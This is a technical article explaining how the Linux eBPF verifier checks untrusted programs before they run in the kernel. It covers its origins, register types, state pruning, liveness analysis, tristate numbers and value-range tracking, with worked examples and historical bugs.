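# The Linux eBPF verifier: checking untrusted programs before they run in the kernel

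## What is eBPF, and why does Linux check a program before running it?

eBPF is a part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that lets users run small programs of their own inside the kernel without changing its source code or restarting the machine. A user compiles such a program into bytecode, the instructions of a simple register machine, and has the kernel run it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet or a call to some kernel function. Code in the kernel works without the barriers that keep ordinary programs out of each other's memory, so one stray write can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. For that reason Linux examines each eBPF program at the moment a user loads it. The verifier, a static checker (it analyses code without running it), accepts or rejects the program, and only accepted programs ever run.

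*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) explains why the older ways of changing the kernel's behaviour suit a company with thousands of servers badly. If engineers edit the kernel itself, every server has to stop its work and reboot, and a rollout across the fleet takes weeks or months. They can also write a kernel module, which loads into a running kernel. However, a module can contain arbitrary C code, so a bug in it can crash the server. eBPF programs also load into a running kernel, but the kernel checks them first.

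### From packet filter to general machine

eBPF stands for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", and the original packet filter was designed to avoid unnecessary copying. Network monitors such as tcpdump run as ordinary processes outside the kernel and usually want only a small share of the packets that pass, so most of the work is wasted if the kernel copies every packet to them. In *The BSD Packet Filter*, McCanne and Jacobson (1993) had the monitor give the kernel a filter instead, a short program that looks at each packet where it lies in memory and returns the number of bytes to keep, or zero to discard the packet. They took the idea of a small interpreted machine inside the kernel from a filter that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford completed in 1980, and redesigned it for newer processors. Their version ran 1.5 to 20 times faster than the earlier filter on the same hardware and traffic.

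The machine was tiny, with an accumulator for arithmetic, an index register, a little scratch memory and a program counter. A filter that accepts all IP packets takes four instructions. The first loads the two bytes at offset 12, where an Ethernet frame carries its type. The second compares them with the code for IP. The third returns a non-zero length if they match, and the fourth returns zero if they don't.

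Each comparison carries two jump distances, one for "true" and one for "false", and both count forward from the next instruction. If every jump goes forward, the program counter always increases, so a filter of *n* instructions visits each position at most once and stops after at most *n* steps, whatever the packet contains. Checking the jump distances is therefore enough to show that a filter terminates, without understanding what it does.

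Memory was harder. IP headers vary in length, so a filter has to compute some of its offsets from data in the packet, and a packet may turn out shorter than the filter assumes. McCanne and Jacobson dealt with this at run time: a load past the end of the packet ends the filter and discards the packet. Yu (2026), in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, shows the same test in the interpreter of Linux 3.19, where it costs a comparison on every load of every packet. (The cost of such tests also made packet filters a natural trial, in 1996, for code that carries a proof of its own safety.)

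Alexei Starovoitov and Daniel Borkmann developed extended BPF (eBPF). Starovoitov first called it "internal BPF", in 2013, according to Edge (2023) in *BPF and security*, and it reached users with Linux 3.18 in December 2014. According to *Classic BPF vs eBPF* in the Linux kernel documentation, the two working registers became ten plus a read-only frame pointer, their width grew from 32 to 64 bits, and programs gained an instruction for calling kernel functions. eBPF reuses most of classic BPF's instruction encoding to make conversion easy, and Linux now translates classic filters into eBPF before running them. Gbadamosi and colleagues nevertheless call it a misconception that classic BPF influenced eBPF at all, and hold that the developers picked the name only because it was familiar.

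eBPF moved the main check from run time to load time. An eBPF program holds real pointers and calls real kernel functions, so a faulty one can do much worse than misread a packet, but testing every access would slow down code that may have only nanoseconds to process each packet. In the talk that Edge reports, Starovoitov compares eBPF with WebAssembly, the bytecode that web browsers run in a sandbox. A sandbox has to contain any code it is given, so it tests the code during execution, whereas a verified program runs with "practically no run-time checks". Division by zero still needs a run-time test, and for loads through certain untrusted kernel pointers, the kernel keeps a table that turns a page fault into a read of zeros.

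Networking and tracing were the first uses of eBPF and are still the most mature. A program attached to XDP, a hook in the network card's driver, can drop or redirect a packet before the rest of the kernel processes it. Facebook used this to absorb an attack of 500 gigabits per second, and Starovoitov put the improvement over earlier defences at tenfold. Tracing programs run when a kernel function starts or ends and collect data about it; Android uses one to measure network use for each host contacted. Security programs can deny operations, and systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, uses one to block the mounting of unwanted file system types. Task scheduling came later. As of autumn 2023, the kernel's maintainers had rejected schedulers written in eBPF, but in 2024 Starovoitov's *Modernize BPF for the next 10 years* named scheduling and security as the areas with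 the most room to grow.

### One program from source to hook

Gbadamosi and colleagues follow a C program that drops all incoming IPv4 packets that use UDP, one of the internet's two main transport protocols. Their account applies to Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, but the kernel has since reached version 7.3.

The program receives two pointers, one to the start of the packet and one just past its end. The compiler clang turns the C source into an object file that contains bytecode and BTF, compact type information that the verifier uses to determine the layout of data and the signatures of functions. A command-line tool then reads the object file and submits the program to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. If the verifier cannot establish that the program is safe, the call returns an error, and a log can point to the offending line of source. Otherwise, the kernel removes unreachable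 instructions and replaces some function calls with equivalent instructions. The JIT compiler then translates the bytecode into machine code, mostly one machine instruction for each bytecode instruction, and makes the result read-only.

The user's tool gets back a file descriptor, a handle for the loaded program. The program doesn't run until another system call attaches it to a network interface, `eth0` in the example. The driver then runs it on each incoming packet. The program drops UDP packets and passes the rest to the normal network code. When the tool closes its handle for the attachment, the kernel detaches the program.

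The classic interpreter checked each packet load separately to make sure it didn't run past the end of the packet. In eBPF, the program's author writes that check, and the verifier confirms that it is there. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* (for Linux 6.17) gives an example in which a program adds 14 to the start pointer and exits if the result is beyond the end pointer. On the path that continues, the verifier records that 14 bytes are readable, so it accepts a two-byte load at offset 12. Without the comparison, it would reject the same load. This one check covers every later access within those 14 bytes.

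### The machine

*BPF Architecture*, a guide from the eBPF-based networking project Cilium, describes a machine with eleven 64-bit registers (r0 to r10), a program counter and a 512-byte stack. Programs can read r10, which points to the stack, but cannot change it. When a program starts, r1 holds a pointer to the context, a structure that describes the event. For the UDP program, the context is the packet. The other general registers start empty, and a program that reads one before writing to it fails verification.

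A call to a kernel function takes its arguments from r1 to r5 and returns its result in r0. After the call, the program can't read the old values in r1 to r5, but r6 to r9 keep theirs. These rules follow the calling conventions of 64-bit processors, so the JIT compiler can map each register to a hardware register and turn each call into a single machine instruction. The limit of five arguments lasted until 2026. A patch on the test service syzbot passes additional arguments through a stack area on x86-64 processors, and the changes for Linux kernel 7.2 include the same for arm64.

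Data on the stack is lost after the event, so programs keep longer-lived data in maps, which are kernel data structures such as arrays and hash tables. eBPF programs can share maps with each other and with ordinary processes. For example, a tracing program can count events in a map, and a monitoring tool outside the kernel can read the counts. For most other needs, a program has to call helpers, which have a fixed interface, or kfuncs, which are ordinary kernel functions that developers have opened to eBPF with no promise of stability. Starovoitov counted 211 helpers and 164 kfuncs in 2024. A program's type determines which of them it may call. *BPF Design Q&A*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that programs cannot call arbitrary kernel functions.

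### What a passed check guarantees

Gbadamosi and colleagues sort the verifier's aims, as of Linux 6.7, into eight properties. In slightly condensed form, an accepted program should behave as follows:

- It reads and writes only inside memory regions open to it, never touches memory after freeing it, and never treats an arbitrary number as a pointer.
- It uses each object according to its type, and passes arguments of the right types to the kernel functions it calls.
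- It releases every lock, reference and piece of memory it has acquired before it exits.
- It does not let kernel pointers, or leftover data on the stack, escape to where ordinary processes could read them.
- It terminates.
- It changes kernel data only through functions that prevent conflicting simultaneous access, and holds at most one lock at a time, which excludes deadlock.
- It respects whatever else the surrounding kernel code assumes at that hook.

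Some of these have limits by design. The verifier ignores conflicting accesses to a program's own map data, since those cannot damage the kernel. Secrecy depends on who loads the program. A tracing program with the necessary rights can read any kernel memory through a helper, because tracing is meant for inspecting the kernel.

The list does not include a guarantee that the program does what its loader wanted, because the verifier works from bytecode and type information, which don't contain the program's purpose. "Safe" here means safe for the kernel, and a program that passes can still do harm. The UDP program passes, but it would cut most machines off from the answers to their domain name queries, which normally arrive over UDP. A tracing program can even use a helper meant for experiments to overwrite the memory of the process it observes; the kernel prints a warning and loads it.

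### Soundness, precision and the limits of any checker

A checker is sound if every program it accepts is safe. Rejecting a safe program is called a false rejection, and the fewer of these a checker makes, the more precise it is. It is easy to make a checker sound by rejecting every program, or to avoid false rejections by accepting every program, but hard to make one that is both sound and precise.

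Yu's slides give a small example in which a program reserves an 8-byte buffer on its stack, reads a length *n* from a map, returns early if *n* is greater than 8 or less than 1, and otherwise calls a helper that copies *n* bytes into the buffer. The value in the map could be any of 2⁶⁴ numbers, too many to test one by one. Abstract interpretation instead runs the program on a description of all of them at once, in this case a range. After the load, the range is 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the program continues past the first comparison, the range narrows to 0 to 8, and after the second it is 1 to 8. Since this single pass covers every possible run, it shows that the copy never goes past the end of the buffer.

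This reasoning is sound as long as no step loses a value. Write γ(*a*) for the set of values that a description *a* stands for, and suppose the checker models an instruction *f* by an operation *F* on descriptions. Then the requirement is

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F(a)).

The new description must include every value the instruction could produce. It may also include values the instruction could never produce, but these make the check less precise. Suppose the same program copied its *n* bytes to position 8 − *n*, so that the copy always ended exactly at the buffer's end. A checker that keeps one range per value would add a length of 1 to 8 to a position of 0 to 7 and get an end point of 1 to 15. It would have to reject the program, even though the program is safe. The verifier in Linux 3.18 tracked only constants, so it could not accept even Yu's original version. Linux 4.9 added ranges, and 4.11 added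 variable lengths for helpers.

Better descriptions reduce false rejections but cannot eliminate them for unrestricted programs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose some program *H* could. Then one could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. *D* loops forever if that program stops, and stops if it doesn't. When run on its own text, *D* would therefore stop if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

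Memory safety inherits the problem. Take any program *P* and build a program *Q* that simulates *P* within permitted memory and, if the simulation ever ends, writes to a forbidden address. *Q* is unsafe exactly if *P* stops. A checker that was sound, made no false rejections and always reached a verdict would therefore decide whether *P* stops, which is impossible. One of the three has to go. (Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking one could try every state, but the 512-byte stack alone has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them.)

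The kernel's check must be sound, and it cannot run indefinitely while a user loads a program. Linux meets both requirements partly by restricting programs. A program without loops always terminates, and if it has *b* two-way branches, it has at most 2ᵇ paths, each of finite length. Checking such a program exactly is possible in principle but impractical, because thirty branches can produce a billion paths. Linux therefore gives up precision as well. The verifier works with descriptions of the program's state that may be too wide, and it rejects any program it has not finished checking after exploring a million instructions, even if the program is safe. According to the kernel's documentation, the only way to learn whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

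Linux began allowing loops again in 2019, first bounded ones and later almost any kind. By 2024 Starovoitov was calling BPF Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation. The form of a program now guarantees much less than it did in 1992, and some of the newer loops rely on a runtime check to stop them.

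## How does the verifier work through a program?

The verifier works in two main stages. It first checks the program's control flow (which instructions can follow which) without looking at any values. It then simulates the program path by path from the first instruction, keeping a description of every register and stack slot as it goes. If any step on any path breaks a rule, the verifier rejects the whole program.

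### The control-flow check

The control-flow check is a depth-first search. The verifier starts at instruction 0, repeatedly moves to a successor it has not yet seen, and backs up when there are none. Most instructions have one successor, a conditional jump has two, and an exit has none. Since November 2025, the kernel has also supported indirect jumps, which take their target from a table and can have many successors. The search follows each edge once, so its running time grows in proportion to the program's size.

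This pass rejects programs that are too long, contain unreachable instructions or jump outside their own code, according to the comment at the top of the verifier's source code in Linux 6.17. The search detects a loop when an edge leads back to an instruction it has reached but not finished exploring. The comment also lists loops as a reason for rejection, but that is out of date, and the simulation now has to handle them.

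### Register types

The description of each register includes a type, which determines what the program may do with it. These are the main types in the Linux kernel documentation for version 6.17:

| Type | What the program may do with it |
|---|---|
| Uninitialised | Write to it, but not read it |
| Scalar (a number) | Calculate with it, but not use it as an address |
| Pointer to context | Access the fields that its program type permits |
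| Pointer to stack | Access the 512 bytes below r10 |
| Pointer to map value | Access memory within the size of the value |
| Pointer to map value, or null | Compare it with null, but not access memory or do arithmetic |
| Pointer to packet | Access bytes that an earlier comparison has covered |
| Pointer to packet end | Compare it with packet pointers |

When a program copies a register, the copy has the same type as the original. Adding a number to a pointer keeps its type and changes its offset, but adding two pointers produces a scalar, because the sum is not a meaningful address. A function call makes r1 to r5 unreadable and gives r0 the function's return type. When a program saves a register on the stack, the verifier also saves the register's description, so a pointer keeps its type when the program loads it back.

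Comparisons can also change a value's type. A map lookup returns "map value or null", and the verifier gives the result an identifier, which all its copies share. If the program compares one copy with null, the verifier treats every copy as a plain pointer to a map value on the non-null branch and as the number zero on the other.

When a program compares a packet pointer with the packet's end, the verifier updates the number of bytes the program can read from that pointer. It also updates the range for every packet pointer that differs from that one only by a constant, because they share an identifier. If the program adds a variable to a pointer, such as the length of a header, the verifier gives the result a new identifier and the program has to compare again. If the variable could exceed 16 bits, even a new comparison gives no readable range, because the addition might have wrapped around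 to an address before the packet.

### A program of twelve instructions

The program below comes from a commit message by the kernel developer Anton Protopopov, in the log of the Linux kernel's *include/linux/bpf_verifier.h, branch v7.0-rc7* (2026). It looks up key 0 in a map and, if an entry exists, writes the kernel's current tick count into that entry. We assume the map is a hash table with 4-byte keys and 8-byte values. The numbering skips 5 because instruction 4 contains a 64-bit value and takes up two places. The right-hand column leaves out r10, which never changes, and registers that the program cannot read.

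| No. | Instruction | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r1 = 0 | r1: 0 |
| 1 | store 4 bytes of r1 at r10 − 4 | r1: 0; stack bytes −4 to −1: zero |
| 2 | r2 = r10 | r1: 0; r2: stack, offset 0; stack bytes as before |
| 3 | r2 += −4 | r1: 0; r2: stack, offset −4; stack bytes as before |
| 4 | r1 = map | r1: map; r2: stack, offset −4; stack bytes as before |
| 6 | call map lookup | r0: map value or null, id 1; stack bytes as before |
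| 7 | r6 = r0 | r0 and r6: map value or null, id 1; stack bytes as before |
| 8 | if r6 == 0 go to 11 | at 9, r0 and r6: map value; at 11, r0 and r6: 0 |
| 9 | call tick count | r0: unknown scalar; r6: map value |
| 10 | store 8 bytes of r0 at r6 + 0 | unchanged |
| 11 | r0 = 0 | r0: 0; r6: map value |
| 12 | exit | end of this path |

At instruction 6, the verifier checks that r1 holds a map and that r2 points to four initialised bytes, the size of a key. At instruction 10, it checks that an 8-byte write at offset 0 fits in an 8-byte value. At the exit, it checks that r0 holds a return value. The verifier then returns to the state it saved at instruction 8, in which r0 and r6 are both zero, and follows the jump through instructions 11 and 12. No paths remain after that, so it accepts the program.

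Without instruction 8, the lookup and the copy still pass, since holding a null pointer does no harm. At the write, r6 still has the type "map value or null", so the verifier rejects the program with the message `R6 invalid mem access 'map_value_or_null'`. The rejection is correct because the program would write to address zero if the table had no entry for key 0.

A null check is not enough if the program ignores its result. The kernel documentation has an example that tests a pointer and then writes through it on both branches. The verifier accepts the first branch and rejects the program on the second, where the pointer's register holds the number zero.

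### References and locks

Some functions give the program a reference that it must release. A socket lookup, for instance, takes a reference that keeps the kernel from freeing the socket. The verifier lists each reference in the path's overall state. It removes the entry when the program calls the release function, or on the null branch of a check, where the lookup found no socket and there is nothing to release. If any entry remains at the exit, the verifier rejects the program.

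The list is separate from the registers because a program can overwrite its last copy of a pointer without releasing the reference. In one of the documentation's examples, a program looks up a socket and then sets r0 to zero. No register contains the pointer after that, but the reference is still outstanding, and the error message gives the number of the instruction that acquired it: `Unreleased reference id=1, alloc_insn=7`.

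Locks work similarly. In Linux 7.1, the state also counts how many times the program has switched off preemption and how many RCU read sections it has entered. (RCU delays the freeing of kernel objects while readers may still be using them.) Until November 2025, the verifier stored only whether the program was inside an RCU section, so it had to reject nested sections. The counter lets it accept them and stop trusting the protected pointers only when the count returns to zero.

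### Why the number of paths explodes

The two branches of the example program meet again at instruction 11, but the verifier does not merge their states, so each later conditional jump can double the number of paths.

Merging the states would avoid this, but the verifier would then reject some safe programs. For example, a program might set r7 to 1 if the lookup succeeded and to 0 otherwise, then test r7 instead of the pointer before writing. When the verifier follows each path separately, r7 is 1 only when the pointer in r6 is valid, so it accepts the write. A merged state would record only that r7 is 0 or 1 and that r6 may be null, so the verifier could not tell that the write is safe and would reject it.

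### State pruning

The verifier keeps separate paths and tries to cut most of them short. At certain instructions it stores the current state as a checkpoint. When another path arrives at the same instruction, the verifier compares the new state with the stored ones. Write γ(*s*) again for all the concrete situations that a state *s* describes. If

γ(current) ⊆ γ(stored),

and every path from the stored state has ended safely, then every path from the current one will too. The verifier can drop it.

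In the Linux 7.1 source code, the verifier compares a new state with a stored one register by register. A stored scalar covers a new one if its range contains the new range and the known bits are compatible. For example, the range 0 to 8 contains 1 to 5 but not 1 to 9. For packet pointers, the new state must have at least as many readable bytes as the stored one. Open references and locks in the two states must correspond. An uninitialised register in the stored state covers anything, since no accepted path from that state can have read it.

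Links between registers also matter. Suppose one path copies r7 into r6 and another does not, and both then check that r6 is small before using r7 as an offset. On the path with the copy, the check also limits r7. On the other path, it does not limit r7, so the access may be out of bounds. The verifier therefore also compares the identifiers that linked registers share. An identifier left on only one register links nothing, but it could still prevent a match. Since February 2026, the verifier has cleared such identifiers before storing a state.

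Storing and comparing states takes memory and time. The verifier normally adds a checkpoint only after at least two jumps and eight instructions since the last one. In the developers' tests, this rule cut memory use by up to half and running time by about a fifth. The verifier also discards checkpoints that rarely match.

### Precision marking

Comparing numbers exactly would prevent many useful matches. For example, suppose one path sets r7 to 1 and another sets it to 2, and the program only writes r7 into a map as data. The difference does not affect safety, but the states would not match because 1 does not cover 2.

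The verifier treats every scalar in a checkpoint as unimportant until it needs the value. In *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, ecree (2019) clarifies that the verifier always calculates the scalar's range, and that marking the scalar as important only determines whether pruning has to compare that range. According to the comments in the Linux kernel's */linux/kernel/bpf/backtrack.c* (2026), a value matters when the program adds it to a pointer, when a function needs it as a constant or size, or when it lets the verifier rule out one side of a conditional jump.

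At that moment, the verifier walks backwards through the instructions of the current path with a set of registers and stack slots that it needs to mark. If r5 is in the set, the set changes as follows:

- At `r5 = r9`, r9 replaces r5.
- At `r5 = 7`, r5 leaves the set, because a constant depends on nothing earlier.
- At `r5 += r3`, r3 joins r5.
- At a load from the stack, the stack slot replaces r5, and at the earlier store into that slot, the stored register replaces the slot.

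Whenever the walk passes a checkpoint, the verifier marks the members of the set as "precise" there. The walk ends when the set is empty. If the verifier reaches an instruction it cannot handle during the walk, it marks all scalars on the path as precise, which is safe but results in fewer matches. A missing mark, however, can cause the verifier to skip an unsafe path, as happened in CVE-2023-2163.

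Marks are also why the verifier has to wait before it uses a checkpoint. Until every path from the checkpoint has finished, one of them may still add a mark. In loops, a path often returns to a checkpoint before all paths from it have finished, so the verifier has to compare all live scalars there as if they had marks.

### Liveness

Liveness analysis removes whole registers and stack slots from the comparison. A register is live at an instruction if the program may still read its present value. For an instruction *i* that can read the set *R*ᵢ and certainly overwrites the set *W*ᵢ,

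live before *i* = (live after *i* \ *W*ᵢ) ∪ *R*ᵢ,

where "live after *i*" is the union of the sets before all its successors. In the worked program, the exit reads r0, and instruction 11 overwrites r0 without reading anything. No general register is therefore live before instruction 11. One path arrives there with a map pointer in r6 and the other with zero, two types that would never match, but both are dead. If the verifier has stored a checkpoint at 11, the second path ends there.

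Up to Linux 6.17, the verifier collected liveness for stack slots during the simulation. It propagated each read back through the chain of earlier states until it reached a write. The resulting information was exact for each path but incomplete until the paths had ended, so it was of little use inside loops.

Eduard Zingerman (2025) began to replace this scheme in March with the patch series *bpf*. His patches calculate the live registers once, before the simulation, from the control flow alone. In September he based the analysis of stack slots on the control-flow graph as well, a change included in Linux 6.18. The new analysis does not distinguish between paths that reach the same instruction, so it sometimes keeps a slot that the old one would have discarded. Zingerman reported that one of about 4,000 test programs took 24% more steps to verify, though most hardly changed. He also ran both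 analyses side by side and found no case where the new one discarded a slot that the old one still needed.

The September version still gathered its reads and writes during the simulation. In April 2026, Starovoitov and Zingerman made the stack analysis fully static, a change included in Linux 7.1. Because a function can receive a pointer into its caller's stack frame, a forward pass first works out which registers may point into which frames. A backward pass then applies the equation above. The analysis treats the two halves of each 8-byte slot separately.

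The results were uneven. Among 134 programs from Cilium, the number of processed instructions fell from 60,911 to 20,962 for one program but rose from 42,673 to 60,855 for another. It rose by more than 5% for eleven of them. All 134 still passed, and the program with the highest count needed about a quarter fewer instructions. But in a larger set from Meta, the highest count rose from 434,763 to 666,036. The counts probably rose because a static analysis also includes reads on branches that the simulation would rule out. In the summary of changes for 7.1, Torvalds and Starovoitov say that verification time halved for some programs.

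Zingerman wants to handle precision the same way, with equations over the control-flow graph, which would make most of the backward walk unnecessary. Linux 7.1 still contains that walk. A further step would be to estimate value ranges before the simulation to help with loops, but he described this part as "very hand-waving" in the abstract for his 2025 talk, *Moving BPF verifier towards classic data flow analysis techniques*.

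## How does the verifier know what values a register can hold?

The verifier tracks the possible values of offsets and lengths so that it can check whether an access stays in bounds. It describes each number by both its bits and its range, because some sets of numbers fit one description much better than the other. For example, a range can express "1 to 100" but not "a multiple of 8". A bit pattern can express the multiples of 8 exactly, but its closest match for "1 to 100" is 0 to 127. The verifier uses the same descriptions for the variable part of a pointer's offset.

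### Tristate numbers

A tristate number, or tnum, records for each bit whether it is 0, 1 or unknown. The pattern 01x0, for example, stands for 4 and 6. The kernel stores a tnum as two 64-bit words, a value *v* and a mask *m*. A 1 in the mask marks an unknown bit. The value holds the known bits and has zeros in the unknown positions, so 01x0 becomes *v* = 0100 and *m* = 0010. The pair stands for the set

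γ(v, m) = {x : x & ~m = v},

where & is the bitwise "and" and ~ flips every bit. With *k* unknown bits, the set has 2ᵏ members, from *v* up to *v* + *m*.

Even the tightest tnum for a set of numbers can include numbers outside the set. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath, 2026) gives the example of 3, 5 and 7. Written in four bits, these numbers all start with 0 and end with 1, while the middle two bits vary. The tnum is therefore 0xx1, which also includes the number 1.

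Bitwise operations are easy. In an example from Yu, a register holds 1010xxxx, any number from 160 to 175, and the program "ands" it with 11110000. The unknown bits disappear, and the result is exactly 160. Addition is harder because an unknown bit may or may not cause a carry into the bits above it. The kernel handles all 64 bits at once. Here it adds 0x01 (1 or 5) and 00x1 (1 or 3), shortened to four bits:

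| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the values, which gives the smallest sum | 0001 + 0001 | 0010 |
| Add the masks | 0100 + 0010 | 0110 |
| Add both results, which gives the largest sum | 0010 + 0110 | 1000 |
| Mark the bits where the smallest and largest sums differ | 0010 xor 1000 | 1010 |
| Also mark the bits unknown in either operand | 1010 or 0100 or 0010 | 1110 |

The last line is the new mask. The new value is the smallest sum with the masked bits set to zero, which is 0000. The result is therefore xxx0, which covers the even numbers from 0 to 14, although the only possible sums are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The last step is needed because the bit worth 4 is 0 in both the smallest and the largest sum but 1 in the two sums between them.

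Four of the eight numbers in xxx0 can't occur, but no tnum could be tighter, because each of the three unknown bits varies among the possible sums. Edamana and colleagues used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that tnum addition gives the tightest possible tnum at every bit width.

### A more precise multiplication

The kernel multiplies tnums much as people multiply on paper. For each 1 in the multiplier, it adds a copy of the other number, shifted to that bit's position. Suppose a register holds 00x1 (1 or 3) and the program multiplies it by 3. The lowest bit is 1, so the running total becomes 0011. The next bit is unknown, so the kernel may or may not have to add 0110.

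The algorithm that the kernel used before Linux 6.18 added 0xx0 in this situation. This allowed additions of 2 and 4, although only 0 and 6 are possible, because both unknown bits come from the same bit of the multiplier. The result was xxx1, any odd number. The algorithm by Edamana and colleagues, which replaced it in 6.18, calculates both outcomes, 0011 without the addition and 1001 with it, and takes their union, the tightest tnum that contains both. The result is x0x1, which allows 1, 3, 9 and 11. The true products are 3 and 9.

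The difference can decide whether a program passes. One of the kernel's test programs does this multiplication, isolates the bit worth 4 and, if that bit is set, jumps to code that returns a forbidden value. The verifier can rule out that jump if it computes the product as x0x1, but it rejects the program if it computes xxx1.

On all pairs of 8-bit tnums, the new algorithm gave the tightest possible result in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for the old one. For random 31-bit operands, it was more precise than the old one in 96% of cases. That share falls to 43% at 32 bits and 0.5% at 64 bits, where products can overflow the register. The new algorithm is also sometimes less precise. For example, multiplying 7 by 01x1 (5 or 7) gives 35 or 49. The old algorithm keeps the bit worth 32, which both products contain. The new one loses it because it mixes known and unknown bits in its running total,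 and uncertain carries accumulate. The new algorithm is also slower, taking an estimated 1,352 processor cycles per multiplication instead of 875.

The soundness proof goes through the multiplier bit by bit. Assume that the real running total *c* belongs to the tnum for the running total. If the next multiplier bit is unknown, the real total becomes either *c* or *c* + *b*, where *b* is the shifted number. The union contains both, so the assumption still holds for the next bit. An earlier machine-checked proof for the old algorithm used an automatic solver and covered only widths up to 8 bits, whereas the Rocq proof covers every width. The Rocq proof applies to the algorithm and to a C version that differs slightly from the kernel's, because the verification tool can't handle the way the kernel's code passes tnums between functions.

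### Why one range was not enough

In Linux 4.9, the verifier stored a single range for each register, with a signed minimum and an unsigned maximum. This was a mistake because eBPF has both signed and unsigned comparisons, and the same 64 bits can represent −8 in a signed comparison and 2⁶⁴ − 8 in an unsigned one.

Borkmann (2017), in *[PATCH net 1/5] bpf*, describes a program that exploited this, after a report by the kernel developer Edward Cree:

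1. The program stores −8 on the stack and loads it into r1. The verifier did not follow numbers through the stack, so it treated r1 as unknown.
2. The program exits if r1 is greater than 2⁶⁴ − 1, unsigned. No number is, so it always continues. The verifier recorded a minimum of 0.
3. The program exits if r1 is greater than 1, signed. −8 is not, so it continues. The verifier recorded a maximum of 1.
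4. The program adds r1 to a pointer to a map value and writes a byte there.

The verifier had combined half of an unsigned range with half of a signed one. It calculated that r1 was 0 or 1 and accepted a write that lands eight bytes before the map value. It made the same mistake with a length in a second program. There it calculated a length of 1 to 2, but the program passed −7 to a helper, which would read it as a number above four billion.

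Borkmann's immediate fix was to discard a register's bounds whenever a signed comparison followed an unsigned one, or the reverse. This was safe but lost information, and he saw a small risk of breaking existing programs. He considered the alternative, tracking signed and unsigned bounds separately, too large a change for a bug fix.

Cree made that change in *bpf/verifier* for Linux 4.14, which also introduced tnums. The verifier now kept separate signed and unsigned minimums and maximums for each register. With these bounds, the unsigned comparison in the program above doesn't narrow the register's bounds, and the signed one only limits the signed maximum to 1. The unsigned maximum stays at 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the verifier rejects the write.

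Cree also removed an older limit under which the verifier treated any bound of 2³⁰ or more as unknown. Some operations remained deliberately crude. For example, if either factor in a multiplication might be negative, the new code discarded the ranges and kept only what it could derive from the tnum.

### The lower half of a register

Even with separate ranges, the verifier could still reject safe, ordinary C code. For example, a program might declare a length as `int` and check that it lies between 0 and 64. An `int` has 32 bits, so the compiler may compare only the lower half of the 64-bit register. The verifier kept no bounds for that half, so it could reject the program for using the whole register as a length. Programmers got around this by switching to 64-bit types or marking variables `volatile`, which restricts how the compiler may optimise them.

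Fastabend (2020), in *[bpf-next PATCH v2 2/7] bpf*, added signed and unsigned bounds for the lower half of each register in Linux 5.7. A 32-bit comparison now narrows those bounds. If the verifier also knows that the upper half is zero, it can copy them to the whole register. It often knows this because every 32-bit arithmetic instruction in eBPF sets the upper half of its result to zero.

The change was urgent because the verifier had wrongly treated certain kernel functions as never returning negative numbers. Once the developers corrected this, the verifier would have rejected some programs it used to accept, and Fastabend wanted the extra precision in place to prevent that.

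### How the descriptions correct one another

From Linux 5.7 on, the verifier kept eight bounds and a tnum for each register. A possible value has to satisfy all of them at once. After an arithmetic instruction or a comparison, the kernel uses each description to tighten the others:

- A tnum limits the unsigned range to between *v* and *v* + *m*.
- A range gives the tnum the leading bits that its minimum and maximum share. For 8 to 11, or 1000 to 1011, these are 10, so the tnum becomes 10xx.
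- An unsigned range of 0 to 8 means the same in signed terms, so it also becomes the signed range. A signed range of −8 to 1 doesn't carry over, because its unsigned equivalent consists of two pieces at opposite ends of the scale.
- Bounds on the whole register can tighten those on its lower half, and the other way round.

One correction can make another possible, so the order matters. Yu's slides show a version of this code that runs one of its steps twice in a row.

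Even so, the corrections can stop too early. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register with the range 10 to 14 and the tnum 1x0x, which stands for 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 satisfy both. The tnum lowers the maximum from 14 to 13 but can't raise the minimum, because its smallest member is 8. The new range, 1010 to 1101 in binary, can't refine the tnum, because its two ends share only the first bit, which the tnum already contains. The kernel therefore stops at 10 to 13 with 1x0x, although 12 to 13 with 110x would be exact.

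The verifier updates the range and the tnum using only each other's outer limits and leading bits, so it does not detect that the range extends into a gap between two values the tnum allows. Vishwanathan and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate the exact result of combining a range with a tnum.

### Impossible branches

When the verifier reaches a conditional jump, it first tests whether its descriptions of the register values already determine which branch will run. If they don't, it follows both branches and narrows the descriptions on each. Sometimes the test fails to detect that a branch can never run.

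Suppose r1 has the range 0 to 15 and the tnum 1111, so its value must be 15, and the program jumps if r1 is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the jump as possible and narrowed the range to 0 to 10 on that branch. This contradicted the tnum. When the verifier then used the tnum to correct the range, it raised the minimum to 15 but left the maximum at 10.

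Before Linux 7.2, the verifier's ranges could not express that no value is possible. When the verifier detected a range whose minimum was above its maximum, it reported an error, reset the register to completely unknown and kept checking the branch. This didn't endanger the kernel, because the branch never runs. But the verifier could reject the program for an unsafe instruction in that branch, or use up its limit of a million instructions checking it.

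For years, these reports came from fuzzers, which generate large numbers of test programs automatically. In Starovoitov's *Merge branch 'fix-invariant-violation-for-single-value-tnums'*, the developer Paul Chaignon describes what he believed was the first case in a real program. It sometimes stopped Cilium from starting. A register had the range 3584 to 3840 and a tnum that allowed only those two numbers. After a comparison ruled out 3584, only 3840 remained. But the ordinary corrections left the range at 3585 to 3840 and the tnum unchanged, so the verifier would still treat a comparison with 3840 as having two possible outcomes.

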